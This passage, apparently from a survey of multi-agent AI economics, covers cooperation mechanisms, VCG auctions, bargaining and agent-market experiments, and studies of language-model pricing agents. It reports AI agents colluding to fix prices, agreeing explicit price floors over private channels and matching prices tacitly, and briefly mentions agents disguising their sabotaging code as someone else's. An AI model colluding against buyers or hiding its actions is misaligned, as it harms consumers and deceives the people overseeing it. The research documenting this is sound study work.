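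The "mean" column is calculated as if all six models were equally common. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics to simulate users switching to models that earned more. Without a mechanism, selection drove out the more cooperative GPT-4o and the average payoff fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average payoff rose almost to the level of full cooperation.

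Under these mechanisms, models that exploit others or misunderstand the rules lose ground to models that cooperate with one another. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points against the initial mix of models. Each agent gets 1.5 when everyone cooperates, so Qwen was profiting at others' expense. Against the final mix, it earned 1.47.

The simulation started from measurements of how each combination of models played and changed only how common each model was. The models themselves didn't learn. The near-perfect scores therefore show that some of the six models cooperate well together under each mechanism, but not how those models would fare against a new one trained to exploit them.

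### Why reputation did badly

The low reputation scores come partly from early defection. In the public goods and traveller's games, every model except the two Geminis free-rode or undercut in 50–100% of first rounds, before anyone had a record. When partners change, a few early defectors can spoil many later interactions.

The models then punished defection but did not reward cooperation. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Agents therefore gained little from a good record, which removes the incentive to cooperate that reputation depends on.

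More information didn't help, although in theory agents need higher-order records to tell punishment from cheating. The models may have struggled with long, nested histories. In additional tests with the prisoner's dilemma, both reputation systems did best when agents saw two past rounds rather than three or four. They also did better with a continuation probability of 0.7 than with 0.8, even though a higher probability should give agents more incentive to cooperate. But these differences are small and could be partly due to chance.

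Reputation's scores also don't include the boost from selection. Agents change partners every round under reputation, so the researchers couldn't build the table of match-ups that the simulation needs. The scores are comparable with the other means but not with the figures after selection.

### How far the results go

The researchers ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times. The study includes more than 50,000 decisions, so the broad pattern is fairly secure, but many individual results are not. For example, Claude averaged 0.85 points, plus or minus 0.62, in the public goods game with contracts, where the difference between universal defection and universal cooperation is 0.5.

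The ranking of the mechanisms also depends on the game. Repetition ranked first in the trust game, but its overall mean across the four games has a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the difference between its mean and mediation's. The means also depend on which models were tested, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lowered several of them. None of the six models is among the leading models of late 2026.

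The larger limitation is that the simulation guaranteed all the conditions the mechanisms need. Agents saw one another's moves without error, the mediator always kept to its plan, and payments happened automatically. In Anthropic's migration experiment, agents disguised their code as someone else's, so a contract against sabotage would first have needed a way to establish who had done what. Deployed agents also have far more possible actions than the two to four in the simulation, and a contract can only penalise the ones its drafters thought of.

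Finally, the scores count only the players' payoffs, so a contract that helped sellers keep prices high would score close to 1. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could support collusion.

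## Payments, auctions and dividing joint gains

A contract can punish sabotage only if somebody can see who committed it. Picking the most valuable option for a group is harder, because only agent A knows how much it values Rust, and A may gain by exaggerating. Mechanism design is the part of game theory that deals with such problems by choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested agents with private information produce the outcome the designer wants.

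### The revelation principle

A designer could use sealed bids, rounds of offers, points to spend or countless other rules. The revelation principle lets the designer consider only direct mechanisms, which ask agents for their values. If any mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, some direct mechanism produces the same outcome with honest answers as an equilibrium.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose there are three bidders, each of which knows only its own value for the item and thinks the others' values are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. In equilibrium, each bids two-thirds of its value. Now suppose the auctioneer instead asks the agents for their values and places the two-thirds bids for them. An agent that lies only changes the bid placed for it, and it could have made that same bid in the original auction.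 Bidding two-thirds of its true value was already its best response to the others doing the same, so it gains nothing by lying.

Theorists use the revelation principle mainly to prove that no mechanism can reach a given goal, since they only have to rule out honest direct mechanisms. It is less useful as practical advice because the direct version of a mechanism can have extra equilibria in which agents lie, and because agents have to trust the auctioneer not to exploit the values they reveal.

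### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

In the auctioneer's direct version, honesty is best only if the other bidders are honest too. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that a bidder can never do better by lying, whatever the others report. William Vickrey published the auction version in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves generalised it in the early 1970s.

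Each agent *i* reports a value *v̂<sub>i</sub>*(*o*) for every option *o*. The rule chooses the option with the highest reported total,

*o*\* ∈ arg max<sub>*o*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *v̂<sub>i</sub>*(*o*),

and charges each agent the loss it causes the others:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = max<sub>*o*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *v̂<sub>j</sub>*(*o*) − Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *v̂<sub>j</sub>*(*o*\*).

In the migration example, A values Rust, TypeScript and Go at 9, 2 and 0, B at 0, 6 and 2, and C at 1, 0 and 5. The charges depend on what the group would choose without each agent:

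| Reports counted | Rust | TypeScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | **10** | 8 | 7 |
| Without A | 1 | 6 | **7** |
| Without B | **10** | 2 | 5 |
| Without C | **9** | 8 | 2 |

Rust wins. Without A, the others would have chosen Go and received a total value of 7. Under Rust they receive only 1, so A pays the difference of 6 and has a net gain of 3. B and C pay nothing because Rust would still have won if either one had been absent.

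To see why lying doesn't help, write out agent *i*'s payoff after the charge:

*v<sub>i</sub>*(*o*\*) + Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *v̂<sub>j</sub>*(*o*\*) − max<sub>*o*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *v̂<sub>j</sub>*(*o*).

The agent's report has no effect on the last term. The rest is the group's total value, calculated from the agent's true values and the others' reports. If the agent reports honestly, the rule maximises this total, so no lie can improve on it.

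For example, if A tries to cut its bill by reporting only 5 for Rust, TypeScript wins with 8. A then pays 1 for an option worth 2 to it, for a net gain of 1 instead of 3. If B reports 9 for TypeScript, TypeScript wins with 11, but B pays 8 for an option worth 6 to it.

When the only decision is who gets a single item, the rule becomes the second-price auction. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to the agent that would otherwise have won it.

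### Collusion and false names

The guarantee covers one agent lying alone. Suppose B and C each report 20 for Go and leave their other reports unchanged. Go now wins with 40. Removing either agent's reports would leave Go with 20, still enough to win, so neither pays anything. B gets 2 instead of 0 and C gets 5 instead of 1, while the group's total drops from 10 to 7.

Each agent's false report spares the other agent from having to pay. If B reported honestly while C still lied, Go would still win, but C would have to pay 7 for an option worth 5. C therefore has to trust B, but B gets 2 whether or not it lies, so it has no reason to break the agreement.

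An agent that registers two identities can manipulate the result without having to trust another agent. If C registers a second identity and reports 20 for Go under each name, Go wins with 42 and C pays nothing under either name. Under a single name, C would have had to pay 7 to make Go win.

Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara named this tactic false-name bidding. In 2004 they proved that when an auction sells several items, no rule can always allocate them efficiently, protect honest bidders from loss and prevent anyone from gaining by using false names. A second-price auction of a single item is safe because a second name can only raise the price its owner pays.

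### Where the money goes

The 6 points that A pays have to leave the group. If the designer gave half of them to B, B could raise its share from 3 to 4 by reporting 4 for Go instead of 2, because A's charge would rise to 8. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no rule can make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the best option and have payments that sum to zero in every case.

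In a trade between two parties, the rule produces a deficit instead. Suppose a seller values an item at 40 and a buyer values it at 100. The buyer pays 40 for the value the seller loses, and the seller receives 100 for the value the buyer gets. Somebody else has to supply the difference of 60, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can bring about every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller if honesty has to be an equilibrium, both sides have to be willing to take part and no outsider adds money. Their theorem applies when each side's value is private and neither can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.

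The loss can be moderate. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The two sides name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, they trade only if the item is worth at least 25 more to the buyer than to the seller. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but still realise 84% of the possible gain, because the missed trades are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised mechanism does better in this case.

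### Language models as bidders

These results assume that each agent has fixed values. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that a language model's preferences depend on its prompt, and that for any VCG mechanism some choice of prompts makes honest reporting a losing strategy. This shows that the guarantee can fail but doesn't establish how often it does. The argument is also much weaker if the values that matter are the user's, because reporting them honestly is still best for the user. The practical question is then whether the agent reports them correctly.

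Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, compared a sealed second-price auction with an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. Each auction had three bidders, each with a private value between $0 and $49. The two formats have the same allocation and payment rule, but the right choice is easier to see in the clock auction. An agent that leaves while the price is below its value earns nothing, and it can't lose money by staying until the price reaches that value.

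| Model | Average error, sealed bid | Average error, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The negative numbers mean that the models bid too little, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid too much. The models' written plans suggest that they were reasoning as if they were in a first-price auction. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 60–68% of cases, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

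A prompt that laid out the possible payoffs reduced the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.29. The models' plans showed no better understanding of why honest bidding was safe, so a designer who judged the prompt by those plans would have missed its effect. Asking the models to think about their opponents made the bids worse.

Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, erred by only three cents on average. But when Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many of these cases, it correctly derived the two-thirds formula for a first-price auction, but that formula did not apply to this auction. GPT-5 bid its true value under either wording. A dominant strategy therefore helps an agent only if it recognises which game it is playing.

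Checking only who wins an auction can miss bidding errors. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two small Llama models in second-price auctions where the bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value won all 30 auctions with each model. One model's winning bid was always 90, but the other's ranged from 75 to 100 and was 90 only once. Any bid above 65 would have beaten an honest runner-up, so the test was too easy for these errors to change the winner.

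### Bargaining between agents

Most deals between agents have no auctioneer. Albayaydh and Zhao also had pairs of agents divide two goods between them, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and its partner had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its favourite good yields the maximum total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. Pairs that reached a deal in free conversation averaged 75–76%, about the same as an equal split. Requiring a fixed message format raised this to 76–84%.

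*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a much larger test, covering nine models and 9,840 negotiations. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who did not. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible gain, before subtracting any cost of delay.

However, they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. At the experiment's discount rates, this delay destroyed 21–34% of the possible gain. Liang and Xu call the discounting a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses from delay, and a few extra messages between programs would usually lose far less.

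The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for flagship models. A simple program that calculates the profit before signing would catch these mistakes.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) held a tournament of 15,000 price negotiations among five models, including o3 and GPT-4.1. In a third of the negotiations, the item was worth more to the seller than to the buyer, so the right outcome was no deal. Depending on the model, sellers still accepted a loss in up to 2.3% of these cases, and buyers in at most 0.4%.

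The most successful model opened far above its cost and then made measured concessions. It got both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of deals, even though hard bargaining can lose deals. Bergemann and colleagues also found that even the strongest agents missed some worthwhile trades. For context, they cite the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that some missed trades are unavoidable when values are private. A missed trade is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than a deal at a loss, which an agent can always refuse.

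### Proposals for agent economies

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose using auctions to share resources among people's AI assistants. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), each user gets the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agent uses to bid for computing power, data or priority in a queue. The aim is to pass the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, which is met when no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

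Equal budgets also limit how far an agent can exaggerate, because currency spent on one item can't be spent on another. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid better with the same budget, and that people without agents would need some other way to be heard. They suggest credentials and registration for agents, which equal budgets would require anyway, because an agent with two names would otherwise get two budgets.

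*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) uses auctions within a single workflow. Agents bid for each step, and a small neural network sets each agent's bid. The second-price version fixes every bid at the agent's estimated value, so it can't show whether agents would choose to bid honestly.

### Tests of agent markets

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and dealt with the businesses' agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase satisfied a customer only if it included every item and amenity they wanted. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible consumer welfare.

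When agents used an ordinary search tool, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced consumer welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. In such a market, businesses would compete on speed, and customers would gain little from agents that can compare hundreds of offers.

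In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. The agents then traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

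The researchers also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

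Participants barely noticed the difference between the models, rating Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, so the experiment can't show how agents would fare against a business trying to exploit them.

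A stronger model isn't always a better bargainer. Liang and Xu found that Alibaba's highly capable flagship Qwen model was the weakest seller against other companies' flagships, keeping 27% of the gains.

The two studies also found different effects from instructions, but they tested different kinds. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively, which changed only its style of play, had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the prompts changed the game itself by setting how much each side lost by waiting, and both sides knew the figures. The patience set in the prompts explained 90% of the variation that the design could account for in how the agents split the gains.

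### The Shapley value and the core

Agents that earn something together have to divide it. Suppose A owns a dataset that is worthless without a model to process it, and B and C each own a suitable model. A coalition *S* can earn *v*(*S*), which is 60 if *S* contains A and at least one other agent, and 0 otherwise.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, pays agents according to what they add. Imagine the agents joining one at a time, and credit each with the increase in earnings when it arrives:

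| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **10** | **10** |

For *n* agents, the average over all orders is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

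where the sum runs over all coalitions *S* that don't contain *i*. Shapley proved that this is the only division with four properties. It pays out everything the group earns, treats interchangeable agents alike, gives nothing to an agent that never adds anything, and pays the sum of the separate shares when two games are combined.

None of these properties stops agents from leaving. Under the Shapley split, A and B get 50 together, but they could drop C and earn 60. The core is the set of divisions that rule this out. A division *x* of the whole group's earnings is in the core if

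Σ<sub>*i*∈*S*</sub> *x<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *v*(*S*) for every coalition *S*.

Here A and B together must get at least 60, which leaves nothing for C. A and C together must also get at least 60, which leaves nothing for B. The only division in the core therefore gives A 60 and the others nothing. If B asked for even 1 point, C could offer A the same service for less.

B and C can avoid this competition by acting as one agent. Neither side can then gain anything without the other, so the Shapley value gives each side 30. The core contains every division that leaves neither side below zero.

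In other games the core is empty. If any two of three agents can earn 60 and all three together also earn 60, a division in the core must give every pair at least 60. Adding up the three pairs counts each agent twice, so the agents would need at least 90 in total. Under any division of the 60, some pair can therefore do better by leaving. The Shapley value still assigns 20 to each agent.

### Coalitions of language models

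Developers have begun to use the Shapley value to assign credit within fixed teams of language models. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied which teams form. Six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, sorted themselves into groups to answer questions about mathematics, facts and logic. A group's value was its best score in each skill, averaged over the three skills, minus a coordination penalty that rose with the group's size. The members split this value equally.

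The researchers called an outcome stable if no agent wanted to move to another group or work alone. An outcome can pass this test and still fall outside the core, or be in the core and fail the test. The test considers only one agent moving at a time, but the group it joins can't refuse it. Under the core, several agents may leave together, but only to form a group in which all of them gain. Over 2,400 episodes, 400 for each method, the agents reached a stable outcome 41.8% of the time when simply prompted for their preference and 58.4% when prompted to reason step by step. Prompting them to work through skills, gaps and coordination costs raised this to 73.2%. With that prompt, they also gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time instead of 64%.

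However, the researchers checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, without calculating whether moving would raise their payoffs. By the study's formula and skill scores, every agent would earn at least 0.51 alone and less than 0.20 in any group, so six agents that maximised their payoffs would all have worked alone. The 73.2% therefore shows how often the models' stated preferences settled down, which can happen whether the models calculate correctly or make the same mistake consistently. Guo and colleagues themselves emphasise that stability depends more on consistency than on choosing well.

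## Collusion among pricing agents

Competing sellers also face a prisoner's dilemma. They all earn more if they all keep prices high, but each gains by undercutting the rest. In this case, the public is better off if they defect.

### The Bertrand game

In the Bertrand game, sellers set prices simultaneously and buyers then choose a seller. If the products are identical, everyone buys from the cheapest seller. A rival can gain by undercutting any price above cost, so in the Nash equilibrium sellers charge no more than their cost, even if there are only two sellers.

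Most experiments use products that differ slightly, so a seller that charges more than its rivals loses only some of its customers. In the standard version, each unit costs 1 to make and seller *i*'s share of the potential buyers is

*q<sub>i</sub>* = exp((2 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)/0.25) / [1 + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp((2 − *p<sub>j</sub>*)/0.25)],

where the 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives two benchmarks for a market with two sellers. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, is 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is 1.93. With 100 potential buyers, the profits are:

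| | B charges 1.47 | B charges 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.47** | 22, 22 | 37, 12 |
| **A charges 1.93** | 12, 37 | 34, 34 |

The profit-gain index measures how far sellers have moved from competition towards monopoly:

Δ = (π̄ − π<sup>N</sup>) / (π<sup>M</sup> − π<sup>N</sup>).

Here π̄ is the sellers' average profit, π<sup>N</sup> is their profit at the competitive price and π<sup>M</sup> is their profit at the monopoly price. If π<sup>N</sup> is 22, π<sup>M</sup> is 34 and the sellers average 28, the index is (28 − 22)/(34 − 22) = 0.5.

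Some researchers put prices into this formula instead of profits, which can give quite different results. If both sellers charge 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, the price index is 0.5 but the profit index is about 0.7. As prices rise above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising, but the profit index falls because buyers leave the market.

### How high prices last without an agreement

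Suppose both sellers charge 1.93 and can see each other's past prices. If A cuts its price to 1.47, it earns 37 instead of 34 in that round. If B responds by charging 1.47 from then on, A earns 22 in every later round. The same calculation as for permanent punishment in the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that A does better to keep its price high if its discount factor is at least (37 − 34)/(37 − 22) = 0.2. (A smaller cut, to 1.66, would earn A 41 and raise the threshold to about 0.4.)

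Sellers can collude without communicating if each expects its own price cut to bring down prices across the market. Economists call this tacit collusion. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that it is generally legal because competition law focuses on explicit agreements.

A rival can punish a price cut only if it notices it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) derive the threshold when the rival detects a cut with probability ρ. With the profits in the table, the threshold is 3/(3 + 12ρ), which rises from 0.2 when detection is certain to 0.33 when ρ is 1/2 and 0.71 when ρ is 1/10. Both sellers have to meet the threshold, so one impatient seller is enough to end the collusion.

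The folk theorem allows many prices between the two benchmarks, so researchers can't predict from theory which price a particular pair of agents will reach, and they have turned to experiments.

### Q-learning programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how much each price is worth in each situation. The situation *s* is the set of prices from the previous round. After charging *p* and earning π, the program updates one entry:

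*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α [π + δ max<sub>*p*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)].

The new entry is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest one, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best price in the new situation *s*′. The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes experiments.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. When one undercut the other, both charged low prices for a limited time and then gradually returned to high ones. The result also held with unequal costs, unequal demand and more sellers.

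*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews a dispute over what such results mean. Some economists have shown that programs can get stuck at high prices simply because they experiment too little, without any threat of punishment. Q-learning is also too slow for most real sellers. Keppo and colleagues, following the original study, treated training as complete only when a program's preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 rounds.

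### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers. In each round, an agent received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It wasn't given the demand formula and couldn't send messages.

The researchers tested two prompts, running 21 markets of 300 rounds with each. Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The first added that they should not undermine profitability, and the second added that lower prices usually lead to more sales. Neither mentioned cooperation or retaliation. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, and many markets using the first prompt came close to monopoly profits.

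To test whether fear of a price war raises prices, the researchers restarted finished markets from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war. The agent then charged significantly more, which suggests that such reasoning helps cause high prices. Retaliation was mild. With the first prompt, if a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent's next price was about 0.01 lower.

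Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were lower than in the original experiment, but the two prompts differed in the same way. With the first prompt, 76% of markets ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was slightly below the competitive price.

### Sellers that can talk

Anthropic ran Bertrand games in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale prices and each maximised its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

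When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than the price floors, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they were competing.

In an auction simulation described in the LessWrong post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from every major developer also used an optional chat channel to form cartels. One seller proposed that everyone ask for a price of 63 in the next cycle.

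### Differences between sellers

Most of these markets contained only copies of one model, whereas real markets will often contain different models. Keppo and colleagues ran the two-seller game with an open DeepSeek-R1 model and introduced one difference between the sellers at a time, in ten markets of up to 1,000 rounds each.

| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
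| Both interested only in the current round | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one not | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

Differences in patience and information between agents weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. A difference in size had little effect on it, although agents of different sizes took more than twice as long to settle. The language model never reached a stable high price against a Q-learning program that was still learning.

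In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price, which is what a cartel would choose. Differences between the agents brought the average closer to that price. It fell to 2.00 when one agent was impatient and to 2.09 when one couldn't see its rival's prices. Keppo and colleagues count this as weaker collusion, but the lower prices are more profitable for the sellers. If both charge the average price, each earns about 24 at 2.31 and 33 at 2.00.

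Lee studied differences between companies' models. Four sellers ran on the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, in 20 markets of 200 rounds for each combination. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. These are some of the results:

| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
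| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The index for the GPT markets was negative because prices had drifted so high that buyers left, not because competition was fierce, as it might appear. Customers in those markets paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

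Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Their results seem to depend on where prices start and when they stop changing. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every market and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which they stopped changing in 102 of the 120 markets without GPT. GPT kept adjusting its prices, and only 11 of the 100 markets that included it settled.

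The frozen prices don't fit the standard account, in which fear of retaliation keeps prices high. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Prices may have stayed high because the agents had stopped reacting, in which case a seller that noticed could have undercut the others at little risk.

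Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when agents differ, while Lee finds that mixing models can strengthen it. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of variation among agents. Impatience makes undercutting more tempting and missing information makes it harder to punish, so both should weaken collusion. A model from another company has its own opening price and habits, which can push prices either way. Lee's individual comparisons are also uncertain, because none of the seven mixing effects on the main test remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

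### More sellers

Collusion should be harder with more sellers, because each has more customers to gain by undercutting. In Lee's market, a seller that cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 raises its profit per 100 buyers from 20 to 34. In the two-seller market, even the best price cut raises profit per 100 buyers only from 34 to 41.

Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they measured all three markups against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. The table below gives both benchmarks, recalculated from the demand formula, with the price index in the last column.

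| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Observed price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 0.26 |

On this measure, markets with three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price, and those with five were still 15% above the competitive price. Prices in the five-seller markets never settled. The observed price for these markets is the lowest one offered in the last round, so their average price was probably higher.

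In Lee's Claude and Gemini markets, sellers colluded strongly even when there were four of them, and the model seems to have mattered more than the number of sellers. Anthropic's experiment suggests that even larger groups may collude strongly if they have a private channel.

### What the agents can see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested agents selling identical products, where competition should be harshest. When agents saw the full record of everyone's prices and set a new price each round, prices stayed high and buyers kept 15% of the total gains from trade. When agents saw summaries of their own results and chose a mix of prices every 25 or 50 rounds, prices fell close to the competitive level and buyers kept 95%.

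The researchers then made these changes one at a time in a market where the sellers' products differ. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, as did summarising the history. Letting agents choose a mix of prices made little difference. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) likewise finds that when sellers update at different times, collusion depends strongly on which information the algorithms use.

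Hiding prices doesn't reliably prevent collusion, however. In one market, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices still sold, because the rival kept returning to them. It priced just below the rival and earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. Bichler and colleagues ran this mixed market only once. They also ran one market with three agents and one with four, both with full price records, and only the four-agent market settled at the highest price allowed.

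Sellers may adopt language models even where collusion is unlikely. Against four standard learning algorithms, the agents with summarised histories earned 71–72% of the profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting. The standard algorithms were still in their exploration phase, and markets containing only such algorithms can take 100,000 to ten million rounds to become competitive.

### Evidence from real markets

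Field studies of older pricing software can show whether prices rise outside the laboratory. Lee describes a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations in local markets with two competitors. Profit margins rose after both competitors had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software merely predicted demand better, a lone adopter should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations.

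The study was observational, and stations may adopt software for reasons that also affect their margins. The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They used adoption across each station's brand to separate the software's effect from local conditions. This makes a causal effect on margins more plausible, but it can't show whether the programs punished rivals' price cuts or had stopped cutting prices themselves.

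Evidence from online marketplaces is harder to interpret because pricing software can raise prices without collusion. Chen and colleagues found in 2016 that automatic repricing was widespread on Amazon, and Musolff later documented price patterns there that fit tacit collusion. But Brown and MacKay showed in 2023 that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, prices rise for all of them. A slow seller gains little from a price cut if it knows that a faster rival will respond at once.

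Language-model pricing is too recent to have produced much public data, as Keppo and colleagues point out.

### Remedies

Legislators in California and New York have proposed banning pricing algorithms, and a bill in the US Congress would ban communication between them, according to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026). A ban on communication would address Anthropic's price floors but not the many markets in which agents colluded without communicating.

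*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* discusses a narrower rule allowing only algorithms that provably reach competitive prices. The rule would be hard to apply to language models, which have no fixed learning rule to analyse. Low regret alone doesn't always guarantee competitive prices, since some coarse correlated equilibria of the Bertrand game have high prices.

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but this has had mixed results in experiments. When Keppo and colleagues instructed patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. When Garra warned DeepSeek agents that someone was monitoring the market, prices fell only part of the way. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable improvement from a written ban.

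The choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, because GPT-5 Mini also took part in the last experiment. But the games differed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had two firms choose how much of two products to make, and the firms colluded by each taking over one product. Agents can obey a ban on high prices by charging less, but the line between legitimate specialisation and dividing up a market is less clear. Sellers have little reason to add such an instruction anyway, and outsiders would struggle to check that they had.

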